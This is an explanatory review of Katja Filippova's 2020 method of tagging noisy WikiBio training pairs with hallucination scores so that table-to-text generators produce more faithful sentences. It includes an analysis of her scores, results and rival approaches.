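# Katja Filippova's "Controlled Hallucinations": learning to generate faithful text from noisy data

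## Why do text generators state things their input does not say?

Katja Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) proposes a way to train text generators on flawed data without cleaning the data or redesigning the generator. The method scores how much of each training text is unsupported by its input and gives the model that score as a tag during training. When the model generates new text, it is given the tag for the best-supported text.

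Data-to-text generators turn structured data into sentences. The input, or source, might be a weather record, the statistics of a basketball game or a table of facts about a person. In older systems, experts wrote separate rules for choosing what to mention and how to phrase it. Neural systems learn to do both together from examples, each pairing a source with a human-written text. This text is called the target, or the reference when researchers compare a model's output with it.

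Filippova worked with a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network in two parts. An encoder reads the source as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a table first has to become a string, with special markers between its fields. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time. If x is the source and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the target, the model gives the target this probability:

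P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

The model predicts each token from the source and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability the model gives to the target texts in the training data or, equivalently, lowers the log loss, which is the sum of −log P over the target's tokens. An attention mechanism lets the decoder weight different parts of the source at each step, and many systems add a copy mechanism, which can transfer a word directly from the input. Neither mechanism forces the decoder to use the source. The loss also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, pointed out that their model's loss penalizes a wrong nationality no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

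### WikiBio and its noise

Lebret and his co-authors also built WikiBio, the dataset on which Filippova tested her method. It contains 728,321 biographies from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. Each article's infobox, a table of facts, is the source, and the article's first sentence is the target. The sentences average 26.1 words. In *Sticking to the Facts* (2019), Tian, Narayan and colleagues count about 12 non-empty fields per infobox. A program paired the sentences and tables without comparing their facts. On average, only 9.5 of a sentence's tokens also occur in its table, though many of the rest are words such as "was" and "the" that add no facts.

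Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with the infobox of the cyclist Kian Emadi in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*. Its eight fields give his name, full name, discipline (track), role (rider), type (sprinter), professional years, team, and the fact that he has retired. The training target reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". The table supports his name and occupation but doesn't contain his date of birth or nationality. Content in a training target that the source does not support is noise, which some researchers call divergence.

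Most reference texts in WikiBio contain information that their tables do not. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three people judge each pair in a sample. By majority verdict, 62% of the references contained extra information. This figure is uncertain because the judges often disagreed about what a reader may reasonably infer from a table (their agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But Rebuffel and colleagues later got a similar result with different raters, who found only 32.0% of the references fully factual with respect to their tables.

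Training on the Emadi pair rewards the model for giving high probability to "29", "july", "1992" and "british", although nothing in the table predicts them. The model can still lower its loss, on this pair and many others, by learning that in biographies a bracket after the name usually opens a date of birth and a nationality usually comes before an occupation. When the model later receives another table without a birth date, a bracketed date is still a likely continuation, and the decoder fills in a plausible one.

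Lebret and colleagues saw a version of this in one of their weaker models. It described Frederick Parker-Rhodes, a British linguist and mycologist whose infobox does not directly state his occupation, as an Australian rules footballer. They explained that the model had defaulted to the most common occupation on Wikipedia for people who have died.

Training with log loss makes the problem worse. The loss is about 0.7 for a token to which the model assigned a probability of one half, and about 6.9 for a token to which it assigned one in a thousand. Targets that the source cannot explain therefore add a lot to the loss, and the model has to assign them some probability to reduce it. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, argued that this sensitivity, combined with the noise in existing datasets, leads to unfaithful text regardless of the model.

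### Unfaithful and false

Researchers use "hallucination" for fluent generated content that the source does not support. A text is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Neither term depends on whether the text is true. A model that wrote "british" for Emadi from his infobox alone would be hallucinating, even though the word is correct. The Parker-Rhodes infobox says he was born in November, while the first sentence of his article says March. A model that copies November is faithful to its source even if the infobox is wrong.

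In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues measured how often unsupported content is true. Trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. One model had correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article never mentioned. But even for the best system, more than 90% of hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues were still willing to accept true additions in a summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Dhingra and colleagues were stricter about text generated from tables, and told their raters to count any extra information against a sentence, even if it was true or valuable. The stricter rule is the sensible one for a user who needs only a report of the data, since nobody can check an addition against the source.

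### The dispute over causes

Filippova says this kind of hallucination is "primarily caused by imperfect quality of the training data". Neural models need many examples, and people have rarely written enough matched pairs of input and text by hand. Researchers therefore mine pairs using rules of thumb, which introduce noise.

Tian and colleagues, also at Google, granted that noisy references might encourage hallucination, but argued that the underlying problem is that the model learns wrong correlations between parts of its training data. Their example is Frank Lino, a member of the Bonanno crime family. His infobox has a caption ("FBI surveillance photo"), a birth date and a birthplace. A strong baseline with a copy mechanism called him an American criminal defense attorney. They suggested that errors like this arise when the decoder writes what sounds fluent, such as "defense attorney"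 after "criminal", at a point where it should be attending to the table.

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) has been cited as evidence that clean data would not stop generators from making unsupported statements. Its dataset has over 120,000 training examples, and annotators removed from each target whatever the table did not support. Human raters judged 93.6% of the cleaned references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the sentences from two strong models trained on them. One model reversed the result of a rugby match. Noise in the targets can hardly explain a gap of that size. It is less clear that the gap reflects the same failing as an invented birth date, because about a fifth of ToTTo's examples require reasoning over the table, and some of the errors are miscounts or misreadings.

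Maynez and colleagues found that the choice of model made a modest difference to faithfulness even when the data was held fixed. They compared two summarizers that had similar architectures and learned from the same articles. One started from random weights and produced faithful summaries 20.7% of the time. The other started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and produced them 26.9% of the time.

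Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, instead held the model fixed and changed the data. In about 40% of their restaurant data, the description omitted or added information relative to the input it was paired with. After they corrected the pairs, the share of facts that a plain sequence-to-sequence model omitted, added or got wrong fell from 15.94% to 0.97%. This is strong evidence that noise causes errors, but nearly all of the errors were omissions. Additions were rare to begin with (0.06%) and did not fall.

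So by 2020 there was good reason to think that both causes operate, but no one had measured how much each contributed on WikiBio. Although the two explanations are compatible, they led to different fixes. Filippova changed the information that accompanies each training pair, while Tian and colleagues changed the decoder.

### Why the usual score misleads

Noise also spoils evaluation, since WikiBio's test references come from the same automatic pairing as its training targets. The standard automatic score, BLEU, measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. It treats the reference as the ideal answer. Dhingra and colleagues illustrated the consequence with the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His infobox gives his dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation.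 The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which no system could know from the table. They scored three possible outputs, each of which opens correctly with his name and dates:

| How the sentence goes on | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

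BLEU ranks the text with the invented band membership highest because "in the" and "band" match the reference. PARENT, the metric Dhingra and colleagues designed for such data, ranks it lowest.

PARENT compares the output with the table as well as the reference. For precision, a word sequence in the output earns full credit if the reference contains it. If not, it earns partial credit w, which in the simpler version of the metric is the share of its words that occur in the table. "Washington" thus counts as correct although the reference lacks it. Recall has two parts: how much of the reference the output reproduces, with each sequence weighted by w so that "Silkworm" hardly matters, and how much of the table the output expresses. PARENT combines them as

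recall = (recall of the reference)^(1−λ) × (recall of the table)^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the table. Because the two parts multiply, an output has to do reasonably well on both. A final F-score combines precision and recall.

Dhingra and colleagues checked PARENT against human preferences on 1,100 WikiBio tables. Its average correlation with the human ranking of systems was 0.84, against 0.48 for BLEU, but on individual pairs of sentences it matched people's preference only about 60% of the time. Filippova noted that PARENT can miss a paraphrase of a table field and that it rewards a match with the reference even where the table doesn't support it, so a model that guessed "Silkworm" would score well for it. She concluded that human judges have to decide between models that perform similarly.

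### Remedies available by 2020

The obvious remedy is to clean the targets, but this takes careful editing. When annotators for the ToTTo dataset deleted every unsupported phrase, the average sentence shrank from 26.6 tokens to 15.9, and the deletions often left ungrammatical text such as "she at the 1995 World Championships in both individually and in the relay". The annotators then had to replace pronouns and fix the grammar, and a second group corrected the result. Filippova worried that less careful cleaning would easily produce ungrammatical targets, and that a model trained on them would learn to write ungrammatically.

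Dušek and colleagues instead changed the inputs to match the texts, adding to the source any fact that appeared only in the sentence. This is easier to automate than rewriting the sentences. But their program relied on matching patterns they had tuned by hand for restaurant descriptions with at most eight attributes, and it still made mistakes in about a fifth of the 200 cases they checked. WikiBio has 1,740 types of field that occur at least 100 times. Filippova thought the approach suited moderately noisy data, and WikiBio is noisier than that.

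Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation leaves the dataset unchanged but drops the examples with the highest loss during training, on the assumption that these are the noisy ones. Tian and colleagues objected that this is impractical when the text diverges from the input in 62% of examples. It would also discard the accurate parts of each noisy example, such as Emadi's name and occupation. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) later cast doubt on the assumption in summarization, where it reported only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples.

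Tian and colleagues changed the decoder so that it would attend to the source whenever a word conveys information from it. This keeps all the data, but it requires a modified attention mechanism and a more complicated training procedure. Filippova also suspected that the added pressure to attend to the source might make it harder for a decoder to write text as fluent and varied as the targets. Her own proposal avoids these drawbacks because it keeps every pair and the existing architecture, but it needs a usable estimate of how noisy each pair is.

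## How does a hallucination tag control what the model writes?

The hallucination tag comes from controlled generation, in which a user sets a property of the output, such as its length or tense. During training, the model receives the value of that property for each target text as an extra input. It learns how target texts vary with the value, so the user can then choose a value for new text.

Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues did this for length in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (2016). They trained a single model on about 3.6 million headlines, each paired with the first sentence of its article. In one version, before writing each word, the decoder received the number of bytes (roughly, characters) it had left. When they asked this model for a 30-byte headline about the skater Michelle Kwan, it wrote "kwan withdraws from us skating". When they asked for 50 bytes, it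 wrote "kwan withdraws from us figure skating championships".

That version needs a modified decoder. *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2017) also describes a simpler way to control length that leaves the network unchanged: sort the training summaries into length bins that each hold about the same number of examples, and put a marker for its summary's bin in front of each input.

The labels don't have to be exact. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, labeled 2.8 million sentences from movie reviews for six properties, partly with crude rules. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives. A model with these labels had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 23.3, compared with 24.4 for a model without them. Giving the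 labeled model the wrong value for "descriptive" raised its perplexity to 27.2, so it was clearly using the label.

### Filippova's procedure

The amount of noise is harder to label than length because measuring it requires the source as well as the target. Filippova compares each target with its source to compute a hallucination score between 0 and 1. She sorts the scores into five ranges, assigns a tag to each range, and puts each pair's tag in front of its source. The model then trains on all the pairs with the usual log loss. It learns a vector of 256 numbers for each tag, as it does for any other token, so the five tags add only 1,280 numbers to the model.

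When the model writes about a new table, there is no target text to score, so the user supplies the lowest tag every time to request the kind of text that accompanied it in training. The user can request more unsupported content by supplying a higher tag. Filippova suggested that this could be useful for producing adversarial sentences, which sound fluent but are sure to contain something the source doesn't support.

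Filippova's description of the five ranges is ambiguous. She writes that she used quantiles, which would put a fifth of the training pairs in each range. But she also writes that each range covers "20% of the full range", which would put the boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. She later describes the pairs with the lowest tag as 20% of the data, which implies that the ranges contain equal numbers of pairs.

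That reading is also more practical. WikiBio sentences share only about a third of their tokens with their tables, so a typical score based on word overlap would be around 0.6. Few pairs would score below 0.2, so the model would have few examples from which to learn the most important tag. If each tag covers an equal number of pairs, the lowest tag covers about 117,000 training pairs.

### Scoring by word overlap

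The simpler of Filippova's two scores, hal_WO, is the share of the target's distinct words that do not occur in the source:

hal_WO(x, y) = 1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

W_x is the set of words in the source and W_y is the set of words in the target. The sentence about the cyclist Kian Emadi has 14 distinct tokens, counting punctuation. Only "kian", "emadi" and "track" occur in his table, so the score is 1 − 3/14, or about 0.79.

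Rebuffel and colleagues used a score of 80% for this pair as an illustration, and conceded that readers might find it too high. The unsupported birth date and nationality raise the score, but so does "cyclist", because the table has "cycling" instead, and so do "is", "a", the brackets and the full stop, which state no facts.

Such words raise the scores of faithful sentences too. "Kian emadi is a retired track rider." contains only information from the table, but three of its eight tokens ("is", "a" and the full stop) don't appear there, so its score is 0.38. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a sentence is invented. This matters less for tagging, because each pair's tag depends only on how its score ranks against the others, and nearly every biography contains words like "is" and "a".

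Differences in wording distort the ranking more. A target that copies the table's words scores lower than one that paraphrases the same facts, and a sentence that combines the table's words into a false statement can also score low. Filippova recommended hal_WO only where the source and target are in the same language and use very similar words.

### Scoring with two language models

Her other score, hal_LM, uses two models with the same architecture, trained on the same targets, and does not require shared words. Both models receive the target text, but the conditional model also receives the source. Filippova runs both through each target one token at a time. At every step, they receive the true beginning of the sentence and assign a probability to each possible next token.

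If the table contains a birth month, the conditional model should put most of its probability on that month and so predict the target better than the unconditional model, which spreads its probability over all twelve. Filippova expected the unconditional model to predict unsupported content better, because it gives a little probability to every plausible continuation, while the conditional model concentrates its probability on things related to the table.

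A token counts as unsupported if the conditional model's top guess is wrong and the unconditional model gave the true token a higher probability. The score is the share of such tokens in the target:

hal_LM(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ [ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and P_LM(yₜ) > P_LMx(yₜ)]

In this formula, |y| is the number of tokens in the target, yₜ is the true token at position t, and ŷₜ is the conditional model's most probable token at that position. P_LM is the probability from the unconditional model, and P_LMx is the probability from the conditional model. The square bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

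Filippova's example is a table that gives someone's profession as writer but no nationality. The target is "first-name last-name is a french writer". The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| True token | Conditional model's top guess | Unconditional probability | Conditional probability | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first-name | first-name | 0.001 | 0.95 | no |
| last-name | last-name | 0.002 | 0.97 | no |
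| is | is | 0.70 | 0.60 | no |
| a | a | 0.60 | 0.75 | no |
| french | writer | 0.03 | 0.01 | yes |
| writer | writer | 0.04 | 0.90 | no |

One of the six tokens counts, so the score is 0.17. The word "is" does not count because the conditional model predicted it correctly, even though the unconditional model gave it a higher probability.

A paraphrase can also avoid being counted as a hallucination. Suppose the target ended in "author" and the conditional model's top guess was "writer". The guess would be wrong, but the table would still make "author" more likely, say 0.08 with the table and 0.01 without it. "Author" would therefore not count as hallucinated, although it would under hal_WO.

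The two scores differ sharply for one WikiBio target, "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager". The table has no field for his occupation and does not contain the word "yugoslav", so hal_WO is high. It is 0.78 if only his two names match, almost the same as for the Emadi sentence. But hal_LM is zero, which Filippova explained by noting that both occupations can be inferred from the names of his clubs and a field listing his years as a manager.

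Filippova did not explain why hal_LM also failed to flag "yugoslav". Perhaps his name or clubs made the word easy to predict. If so, hal_LM counted a good guess about his nationality as supported by the table. The score measures how much the source helps to predict a word, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the source supports it.

### Why the tag should work

Filippova's experiments tested whether tagging works, but not why. The likely explanation starts with what an untagged model learns from a mixture of clean and noisy targets. If k stands for the tag that a pair would have received, the probability of a target given its source is an average over the tags:

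P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) × P(y | x, k)

An untagged model learns this average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of the targets for tables without a birth date belong to the cleanest group, and that 10% of these clean targets open a bracket after the name, compared with 80% of the others. The overall probability of a bracket is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, so a decoder that picks the most likely token will open the bracket and then have to fill it with a date. With the lowest tag in front of the table, the probability of a bracket falls to 0.1, and the decoder is likely to go straight on to "is".

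Kang and Hashimoto's *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* illustrates the averaging by fitting a single bell curve to two clusters of data, one of valid examples and one of noise. Minimizing log loss put the curve's peak between the clusters, where there was hardly any data. A text generator is more flexible and can learn both ways of writing, but without a tag, no input indicates which one the user wants.

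Tagging also lets the model learn from the accurate parts of noisy pairs. It is hard to predict whether this beats training on the clean pairs alone. Ficler and Goldberg found that separate models trained only on sentences with the desired properties did better than a single model trained with labels when these sentences were plentiful, and worse when they were scarce. The cleanest fifth of WikiBio is a large dataset, so Filippova trained a model on it alone for comparison.

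The closest precedent for a noise tag comes from machine translation. Developers often enlarge their training data by machine-translating text from the target language back into the source language. In the resulting pairs, the target text is genuine but the source text is flawed. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a reserved token in front of these machine-made sources and left the genuine pairs untagged. They proposed that the token lets a model separate what is useful in the synthetic data from what is harmful.

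Their English–French results fit this explanation well. A model trained on genuine pairs had an average BLEU score of 32.8. Adding untagged synthetic pairs lowered it to 29.2, but adding the same kind of pairs with the tag raised it to 34.1. Caswell and his co-authors ran each of these setups only once, although tagged synthetic data also beat untagged for English–German and English–Romanian. They also found that the decoder attended heavily to the tag.

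More recently, Cui, Lu and colleagues trained language models on documents that each began with one of five quality labels (*Introspective X Training*, 2026). The labeled models did better on math and coding tests, but the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers left out the label at test time. We would expect this if the label selects among ways of writing that the model has already learned. However, the label was not meant to measure whether a text is faithful to a source in either case.

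### How it could fail

The explanation depends on the scores being able to at least roughly distinguish supported from unsupported content. hal_LM is weak here because its conditional model is the same untagged generator that Filippova was trying to improve, and it learned from the same noisy pairs.

Suppose that most targets give a birth date whether or not the table contains one. The conditional model will then often predict the opening bracket and the word "born" correctly, so neither token can count as hallucinated. Neither model has much information about the date itself, so which of them gives the true day or year the higher probability may be close to chance. Filippova noted that the contrast between the models becomes clearer as the conditional model becomes more faithful. So hal_LM is least reliable for the noise that the generator has learned best.

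Summarization models do learn such regular noise. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* describes medical summaries that contain the phrase "The evidence is current to [date]", although the input gave no date. Models trained on these summaries reproduced the phrase with incorrect dates. The study also measured the loss on specific details, such as names, dates and numbers, after one round of training. A model-based noise score relies on unsupported details being harder to predict than supported ones. In the medical summaries they were much harder to predict, with an average loss of 1.59 against 0.33. In a set of BBC news summaries, unsupported details had the lower loss (0.95 against 1.35), though this difference was not statistically significant. The model had already been trained on BBC summaries before the experiment, so it had had more time to learn their noise.

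Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found more direct evidence of this problem. They looked at details in generated summaries of BBC articles that were true but absent from the article, such as Jean-Claude Juncker's first name and his title as European Commission President. A model trained on BBC summaries gave many of these details a high probability, while a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries gave a large portion of them a very low probability. The BBC model had apparently learned them from its training data.

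When Cao and colleagues adapted Filippova's two scores to detect unsupported details, word overlap was right 92.9% of the time and comparing two models only 74.2%. But their unconditional model, unlike Filippova's, had not been trained on the summaries being scored, so the 74.2% is only a rough guide to how well hal_LM works.

Word overlap avoids this circularity, but it may link the lowest tag to tables with many fields. These tables have more words for a target to match, so their pairs are more likely to get low scores. Putting the lowest tag in front of a sparse table like Emadi's may therefore create a combination that was uncommon in training. Filippova's model may still handle it, since Ficler and Goldberg's model handled combinations of properties that it had never seen.

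The model might also learn to associate the tag with length. Longer targets have more room for facts that aren't in the table, and Filippova acknowledged that the lowest hal_WO tag may correspond to the shortest fifth of the training targets. A model that learned only to write less would hallucinate less, but it would also leave out facts that the table supports. Filippova therefore had human raters judge whether each generated sentence was faithful and count how many table cells it expressed.

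## Did the tags make sentences about WikiBio tables more faithful?

Human raters judged 51% of the sentences from Filippova's untagged model fully faithful to their tables. When she trained the same model with tags and generated sentences with the lowest one, the figure rose to 76% using hal_WO and 66% using hal_LM.

The model is a small LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The encoder has two layers and reads the table in both directions. The decoder has one layer, and the hidden state has only 128 numbers. The vocabulary contains 16,000 words and pieces of words. Filippova trained the model from scratch, using only WikiBio. She mentions attention but no copy mechanism. The tagged versions differ from the untagged one by a single input token, so any difference in their results should come from the tag.

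She also evaluated two published systems. In *Table-to-text Generation by Structure-aware Seq2seq Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed a model to make better use of the table's structure. Its encoder receives each word with its field name and its position in the field, and its decoder attends to fields as well as words. The model combined five fields from the infobox of the baseball player Binky Jones to generate a sentence saying that he played shortstop for the Brooklyn Robins from April 15 to April 27, 1924. According to Filippova, this system had the best published BLEU score on WikiBio.

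The other system, by Tian and colleagues, aims to prevent hallucination. At each step it computes a confidence score for the next token:

C = A × P(token | earlier tokens, table) + (1 − A) × P(token | earlier tokens)

The left-hand probability comes from the generator, and the right-hand one from a language model that never receives the table. The number A, between 0 and 1, measures how much the decoder is drawing on the table rather than on the sentence so far. A word like "is" gets a high score whatever the value of A, because both models predict it well. A nationality or an occupation is hard to predict without the table, so it gets a high score only if the decoder is attending to the table. During training, the system skips some of the target tokens, mostly those with low confidence. During generation, it favors tokens with high confidence.

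Skipping doubtful tokens in the training targets accounted for much of the gain in precision and mattered more than adjusting the probabilities. PARENT precision fell from 79.52 to 78.25 without the skipping, but fell only to 79.47 without the adjustment.

Their system sometimes stops mid-sentence when the table lacks the information to finish it. Constant Vanden Stock was the honorary president of a Belgian football club, but his table gives neither his nationality nor his occupation. A baseline with a copy mechanism described him as an American figure skater. The confident version gave his dates and stopped after "was a".

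### The results

Filippova collected three ratings of each system's output for 200 randomly chosen test tables. The raters judged fluency and faithfulness on three-point scales and counted how many table cells had their information expressed in the sentence. A faithful sentence contained only information supported by the table or by non-expert background knowledge. She noticed that raters often chose "mostly faithful" for a plausible inference, such as calling someone French because the table lists Paris as their place of birth.

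| System | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage | BLEU | PARENT precision / recall / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged model | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 41.0 | 75.9 / 42.0 / 51.8 |
| With hal_WO tags | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 36.5 | 79.5 / 40.9 / 51.7 |
| With hal_LM tags | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 36.1 | 78.5 / 40.3 / 50.9 |
| Untagged, cleanest 20% of pairs | not rated | not rated | not rated | not rated | 31.9 | 76.3 / 37.7 / 48.1 |
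| Liu and colleagues | 89% | 41% | 55% | 4.7 | 45.4 | 74.0 / 44.0 / 52.8 |
| Tian and colleagues | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 38.1 | 79.5 / 40.6 / 51.4 |

The raters rejected 33% of the untagged model's sentences as not faithful, compared with 18% for hal_WO and 20% for hal_LM. The tags cut the share of clearly unfaithful sentences by about two-fifths. The raters rejected only 8% of the sentences from the system of Tian and colleagues.

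The two tags are almost equal here, even though hal_WO leads by 10 points in fully faithful sentences. Most of that lead comes from the middle category, where 14% of the hal_LM sentences were only mostly faithful, against 6% of the hal_WO sentences. This fits how the scores work, because word overlap penalizes a nationality inferred from a birthplace as much as one with no basis in the table. The lowest hal_WO tag therefore probably taught the model to avoid both.

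Filippova wrote that hal_LM produced better results in the human evaluation, presumably because it allows paraphrases and simple inferences. It had higher fluency and coverage but was less faithful, and the method was meant to improve faithfulness. hal_LM is the better choice for a user who accepts obvious inferences, and hal_WO is better for one who wants only what the table states.

### How large are the differences?

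The paper calls the gains in faithfulness significant but reports no significance test. A rough check is to treat each percentage as a share of 200 independent sentences. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is then

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 200)

The gain in fully faithful sentences is 25 ± 9 points for hal_WO and 15 ± 10 for hal_LM. If mostly faithful sentences count too, the gains are 15 ± 8 and 13 ± 9. Chance in the choice of sentences wouldn't easily explain any of these four gains. For fully faithful sentences, hal_WO's lead of 10 ± 9 points over hal_LM is borderline, and its lead of 8 ± 9 over Tian and colleagues' model could be chance. When mostly faithful sentences count too, Tian and colleagues' model leads hal_WO by 10 ± 7 points and hal_LM by 12 ± 7, and these leads probably aren't chance.

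These margins may be a little too wide, since each sentence had three ratings and the systems seem to have described the same tables. But they leave out differences between raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulations to estimate what differences human evaluations of generated text can detect. With three raters and 100 texts, the most common design, a study would often miss a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Filippova had twice as many texts, but that is still too few to distinguish close scores such as 93% and 96% fluency.

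The margins also don't account for variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one set of results per model. Comparing all five tags on the same trained model would have avoided this problem. Filippova did this for one table with three of the tags, and higher tags produced more unsupported content. She did not measure this effect over the test set, so the evidence that users can increase hallucination as well as reduce it is weak.

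### Did the model leave out more?

Filippova reports, as her main result, that the tags improved faithfulness without changing coverage. In the human ratings, this is true of hal_LM, where coverage stayed at 4.5 cells per sentence, but not of hal_WO, where it fell to 4.3.

PARENT recall fell with both tags, and it fell further with hal_LM, even though hal_LM was the one that kept its coverage according to the raters. PARENT is known to miss paraphrases and to give credit for matching the reference, which may explain the disagreement. The raters' count of cells is a more direct measure of coverage, but the paper does not say how much it varied between sentences. If it typically varied by about 1.5 cells, which is only a guess, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 0.3 cells, so a small loss of coverage could have gone unnoticed.

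All the models tested have higher PARENT precision, fluency and faithfulness than Liu and colleagues' system, but that system has the highest PARENT F-score in the table and the highest coverage. Filippova's claim that all the models outperform it on PARENT and in the human evaluation is therefore only partly right.

None of the other models came close to the BLEU score of Liu's system. Filippova had no explanation for this, but a likely one is BLEU's penalty for short output. When an output has c words and the reference has r, with c less than r, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). WikiBio references average 26.1 words. Tian and colleagues reported an average length of 23.1 for sentences from Liu's system and 17.0 for their own, which gives multipliers of about 0.88 and 0.59. The penalty alone would put their system a third behind, but its BLEU score is only 16% lower, so the words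 it does produce must match the references more closely than those from Liu's system. The tagged models also write short sentences, so their lower BLEU scores are not good evidence that they write badly.

### Filtering instead of tagging

To find out whether simple filtering would work as well as the tags, Filippova trained the untagged model on only the 20% of pairs with the lowest hal_WO scores. Its PARENT precision was barely higher than that of the model trained on all the pairs (76.3 against 75.9), and its recall and BLEU score were much lower.

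The comparison with the hal_WO model is the paper's best evidence that tagging is more than an indirect way of filtering. The lowest hal_WO tag prompts the model to write text like the targets in this same fifth of the data, but the tagged model beat the filtered one by about three points in both precision and recall. It must have learned something useful from the noisier pairs.

It is still odd that cleaner data improved precision so little. The filtered model may have had too few examples, or low word overlap may be a poor sign of noise. Training on a random fifth of the pairs would have distinguished between these explanations, but Filippova didn't report doing this. She also didn't have raters judge the filtered model, because its automatic scores were so far behind.

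### Did the tags just make the sentences shorter?

Filippova raised the objection that a tag might reduce hallucination only by shortening the sentences. She replied that a handful of templates can easily reduce hallucination and that the hard part is keeping coverage high. She also found that Tian's system averaged 17.2 tokens per sentence, hal_WO 17.8 and hal_LM 18.7, and that coverage rose in the same order. She concluded that the lowest hal_LM tag apparently does not just pick out the shortest training targets.

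This only partly answers the objection. Filippova gives no average length for the untagged model, so we can't tell how much the tags shortened its sentences. If mostly faithful sentences count as faithful, the three systems' scores (92%, 82% and 80%) fall as their sentences get longer, as the objection predicts. The stricter ratings fit the objection less well, because hal_WO scored higher than Tian's system even though its sentences were slightly longer. Training the same model with length tags would have been the obvious test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

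Other experiments suggest that brevity alone would have reduced coverage. Tian and colleagues cut two words from each sentence written by their copy-mechanism baseline, to match the average length of their own system's output. PARENT precision hardly changed (from 77.59 to 77.68), but recall fell from 42.12 to 38.16. They shortened finished sentences, though, so the result may not hold for a model that learns to write short ones.

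*Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View* (2021) describes a closer test on WikiPerson, a dataset whose reference texts average 4.33 sentences. The later sentences were more prone to hallucination, so the researchers removed them from the training targets. The resulting models hallucinated less but also covered less of the table. A length tag might therefore have made Filippova's model more faithful too. However, hal_LM's coverage did not fall, which is the best reason to think that it did more than a length tag would have.

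### How strong was the untagged model?

Tian and colleagues had already run a human evaluation with at least 500 sentences from each system. Their raters judged about 87% of the sentences from Tian's system faithful and 66% of those from Liu's. For the same two systems, Filippova's raters judged 68% and 41% faithful. The sentences were probably the same, since the automatic scores in the two papers agree after rounding.

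The definitions of faithfulness differed. Tian and colleagues accepted anything that either the table or the reference supported, and they showed raters the reference as the writer's background knowledge. A birth date missing from the table would pass if it matched the reference. They also told raters to treat valid inferences as faithful and to reserve "mostly faithful" for rare cases. Their figures are therefore closer in meaning to Filippova's combined category, in which the two systems scored 92% and 55%. The numbers still don't match, though both sets of raters clearly preferred Tian's system.

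Their evaluation included a sequence-to-sequence model with a copy mechanism but no special protection against hallucination. About 80% of its sentences were faithful, only 7 points below their full system. In Filippova's combined category, her untagged model was 25 points behind that system, and her tagged models were 10 and 12 points behind. An untagged model that could copy might therefore have done as well as her tagged ones. This inference is rough, because the two groups of raters had different instructions, but it raises doubts about how much the tags would improve a stronger baseline.

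The automatic scores are easier to compare, and they also suggest that the baseline was weak. The copying model had a PARENT precision of 77.6, compared with 75.9 for Filippova's untagged model and 78.5 and 79.5 for the tagged ones. Its recall and BLEU score were no lower than her untagged model's. The two models also differed in other settings, so copying may not explain all of the improvement. Rebuffel and colleagues later reported a precision of 79.75 for an untagged LSTM with copying, slightly above both of her tagged models.

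Her baseline looks normal by BLEU, though BLEU is a poor guide to faithfulness. The baseline scored 41.0, while a plain sequence-to-sequence model that Liu and colleagues trained with a hidden state of 500 numbers scored 42.06.

The model that wrongly described Vanden Stock as a figure skater had a copy mechanism, so having one does not make a tag redundant. A tag might help such a model, but Filippova's experiment did not test this.

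## What happened when other researchers tested and reused the idea?

Rebuffel and colleagues argued in 2021 that a single tag per sentence is too coarse, because the noise is in particular words. For example, a high tag on the sentence about Kian Emadi applies equally to his name, his occupation and his unsupported date of birth.

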